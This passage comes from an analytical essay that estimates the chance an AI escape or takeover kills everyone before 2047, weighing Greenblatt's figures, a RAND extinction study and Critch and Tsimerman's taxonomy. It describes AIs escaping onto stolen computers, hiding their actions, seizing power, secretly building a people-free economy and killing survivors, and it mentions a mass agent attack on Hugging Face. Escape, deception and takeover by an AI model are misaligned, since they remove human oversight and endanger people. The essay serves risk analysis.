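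In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that the AIs' own concern for humans would be enough to spare most people. Someone who accepts that figure but doesn't believe in trade with aliens should think that AIs pursuing rapid expansion would kill most people at least 65% of the time. Greenblatt also raised his own estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%.

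### Whether a little kindness would save us

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would have to want to spare us, however little it gave up by doing so. The Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar panels, leaving a gap for us would mean losing that share of the energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, but Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford it.

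Greenblatt can accept all of this, since he also thinks that AIs with no motive to spare us would kill us. He and the pessimists disagree about whether the AIs would have such a motive. Pessimists often argue that most possible goals give an AI no reason to keep people alive. That may be true, but companies don't choose an AI's goals at random. They train it on human writing and try to make it helpful. The pessimists reply that developers can't choose its goals precisely either.

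An AI that cares slightly about people might still spend nothing on keeping them alive. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. She spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but prefer gaining one more galaxy to keeping the people.

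Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of caring that makes someone give up a small share of what they have. He points out that hardly anyone would kill all the people on Earth to gain a galaxy, even if they could do a great deal of good with it. This shows that such motives can exist, but all his examples are human. The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide some evidence that AIs can acquire similar motives, since some of them made sacrifices for other agents, but those other agents were also AIs, not humans.

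An AI's self-interest might also protect us. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc. If the AI expects to keep taking what people produce for decades, it has a reason to leave them enough to keep working, as a king does with the subjects he taxes. If it doesn't, it may take everything, like a bandit who is passing through. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't escape to a rival AI, and that the AI doesn't care about the future.

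This argument is weak because a king needs his subjects, while an AGI may eventually not need people. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the horse, which could still work after the car arrived, but whose work was often no longer worth the price of its hay. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest while machines still depend on human labour, which could easily be the case for much of the next 20 years. It offers little reassurance once robots can mine the zinc more cheaply than people can.

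### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Killing people might also help an AI to seize power. Greenblatt thinks this is less likely than it sounds, partly because human coups are often nearly bloodless. Commenters object that coup leaders spare the population because they want people to rule over, and an AI may not want that. Greenblatt replies that some regimes get their income from oil or minerals and need few of their citizens. He adds that mass killing can provoke resistance, which a patient AI would avoid by gaining power gradually. He expects more deaths if the AI is only slightly stronger than we are, because we would be a greater threat to it.

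Another commenter thinks the death toll would be either very low or close to 100%. He argues that people would fight machines that were making the planet uninhabitable, and that either they would win early or the AI would wipe them out to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but he says about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

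He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He concludes that an AI takeover would kill 89% of people on average. That follows only if AI never takes over in the cases where fewer than 1% die. If half of people die in the middle group, the average over the first two groups is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. If a third of the 63% were also takeovers, the average would fall to 33/58, or 57%. His 89% therefore leaves out takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people, which are the cases in dispute.

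He may still be right that intermediate outcomes are unlikely, and this matters for extinction. An average death toll of half of all people could mean a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that no one does, or a certainty that exactly half die. We therefore can't infer the chance of extinction from an estimate of average deaths unless we also know how likely each death toll is.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

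Humans are hard to wipe out because they live on every continent, including in deserts and on remote islands. In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it.

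RAND researchers examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because even a war that used every warhead would probably leave survivors. On disease, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying that they couldn't tell whether extinction was likely but "cannot rule out the possibility". They thought ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but that deliberately heating the planet by other means could threaten extinction, although they were unsure what part AI would play.

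The main obstacle to killing everyone is reaching the last few survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Many communities would also isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. An AI would therefore have to keep hunting survivors after society had collapsed, when there might be nobody left to run its power stations.

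The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of causing it, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. None of the extinction scenarios they studied could happen by accident.

RAND didn't study whether industrial expansion could kill everyone as a side effect, as Greenblatt thinks it could, so this finding contradicts him less than it seems to. A remote island protects people from a war or an epidemic much better than from machines that are changing the whole planet's climate. The study is therefore a good reason to lower the 5% and 4% in Greenblatt's table, but it has little bearing on the 15% for industrial expansion. It also gives some reason to expect that expansion to take a long time, because machines can't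 transform the planet until they can maintain and reproduce themselves.

The three routes could also combine. The RAND team notes that an adversary might use several methods together, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

### An adversary cleverer than the analysts

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that Vermeer's team tried to guess the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves, and gave no reason why such an AI would limit itself to three methods. A study like this can show that some methods would probably fail, but can't rule out others.

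A commenter answers that a rogue AI would still have limited tools, and that critics should at least name a method the study missed. Both points have some force. Intelligence doesn't remove physical limits, and a superintelligence would still have to reach the people on the remote island. But three analysts failing to find a method is only weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail too. It is better evidence about an AI roughly as capable as people, because human experts can imagine most of what it could try.

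The Observatory's other objection is that an AI needn't kill everyone to take control. In May 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI with similar power over us could kill everyone later by whatever means it chose.

The occupation of the Netherlands supports this. The occupiers murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, most of the country's Jewish population, who no longer had a government that could protect them. But most of the Dutch population survived. Losing control puts people at the mercy of whoever gains it, so the chance of extinction still depends on the AI's goals.

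### Which extinctions count

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended the killing. It illustrates each class with a story, but only some of the stories involve an AGI that people can no longer correct or stop.

| Who intends to kill | Story | Out-of-control AGI? |
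|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy gradually takes over farmland, and people starve | Yes, if people could no longer stop it |
| A state | Automated armies escalate a war | Only if leaders could no longer call them off |
| An institution | A company fighting governments attacks the public | No |
| Individuals | A small group uses AI to end humanity | No |
| The AI | AI systems seize power and later kill the survivors | Yes |

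The first class includes two dangers. One is Greenblatt's industrial expansion, which comes after AIs have seized power. In the other, people give robots legal rights, buy from them and elect them, until machines own most of the economy and find solar panels more profitable than crops. Greenblatt's 25% doesn't cover this second case, because he excludes power that AIs gain through honest trade. It still belongs in the estimate if the machines are pursuing aims their makers didn't intend and nobody can stop them. It would probably take longer than a violent takeover, although in Critch and Tsimerman's story most people are dead within a few years of the world giving up farming.

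In their last story, the AIs win a war with the help of human allies, then keep the survivors comfortable and entertained. They kill the survivors only after secretly building an economy that can run without people. An observer shortly after the war would see that many people had survived the takeover, and might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

### Whether other AIs could stop it

Greenblatt's 25% estimate applies once AIs already hold all the power, but an AGI can be out of control long before that. Copies of it might be running on stolen computers where nobody can shut them down, while governments still command their armies and most other AIs still obey their owners. If Greenblatt is right about takeovers but only half of the AGIs that escaped went on to take over, the chance of extinction after an escape would be about 12%.

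Yann LeCun expects good people's AIs to defeat the bad ones. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a defensive AI that follows its owners' instructions has to obey the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. A rogue AI could break into a company's computers, but the defensive AI would need permission to go in and delete it. Governments could change the law in an emergency, so this would probably delay the defence rather than prevent it. But a few weeks might be enough for the rogue AI to spread.

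The defending AIs also have to be trustworthy. If one company's training method produces an AI that tries to escape, other AIs trained the same way may try too. In the July attack, hundreds of agents joined in and very few refused, which is discouraging. Defenders from a different company, trained differently, would be safer than more copies of the same model.

The first takeover attempts might be weak, which is one reason for hope. The same essay suggests that an AI which expects its developers to replace it within months might attempt a takeover even with little chance of success, since waiting would mean certain defeat. It might also overestimate its chances. If people survived these failures, they could learn from them. But frequent attempts are dangerous even if each is unlikely to work. If each had a 2% chance of success and people learned nothing, there would be about an even chance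 that at least one of 35 attempts would succeed.

Competition between AIs could help or harm us. In Thompson's model, rival superintelligences treat people better because mistreated people would leave and take their output elsewhere. Greenblatt worries that AIs racing each other to expand couldn't slow down for our sake without falling behind. Competition probably helps us while the AIs need our work and have to attract us, but if they stop needing it and compete for our land and energy instead, they will probably have a reason to push us aside.

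All of this affects how often an escape becomes a takeover. Defences can't also lower the 25%, because that figure already assumes they have failed. The only ones that could lower it are measures that would keep some people alive after a defeat, such as well-stocked shelters in remote places.

### Whether everyone would die before 2047

Greenblatt counts an extinction if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. For the 20-year estimate, everyone has to be dead by the end of 2046. The Observatory argues that an AI in power could take its time. That makes eventual extinction more likely, but it's also a reason to expect some people to be alive in 2047.

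The causes in Greenblatt's table work at different speeds. If an AI killed everyone to seize power, it would do so near the start. Industrial expansion could take much longer to kill everyone, depending on how fast the machines can build more machines. An AI's factories would take ten years to grow a thousandfold if they doubled in size every year, or ten months if they doubled every month. Someone who expects a superintelligence to invent far better machines can reasonably expect the shorter time, while someone who expects it to rely on mines and factories like ours should expect the longer one.

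If AIs took over at the end of 2041, five of the 20 years would remain. Those years might include all the extinction risk from the takeover itself, perhaps half the risk from hostile aims and perhaps a third of the risk from expansion. Greenblatt's figures would then give a 5% + 2% + 5%, or 12%, chance that a takeover killed everyone in time. If only half of escapes led to a takeover, the chance for an escape would be about 6%. With a takeover at the end of 2045, hardly any of the risk from expansion would count, and the same calculation would give about 3%.

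Yudkowsky and Soares would reject these fractions. They expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity quickly and to have no goal of sparing anyone, so an escape in 2041 would, in their view, almost certainly kill everyone by the deadline. That conclusion holds only if they are right about both the AI's aims and its speed. If an escaped AI had a 90% chance of eventually killing everyone, but only a 30% chance of finishing within five years if it did, the chance that everyone would be dead by the deadline would be 27%.
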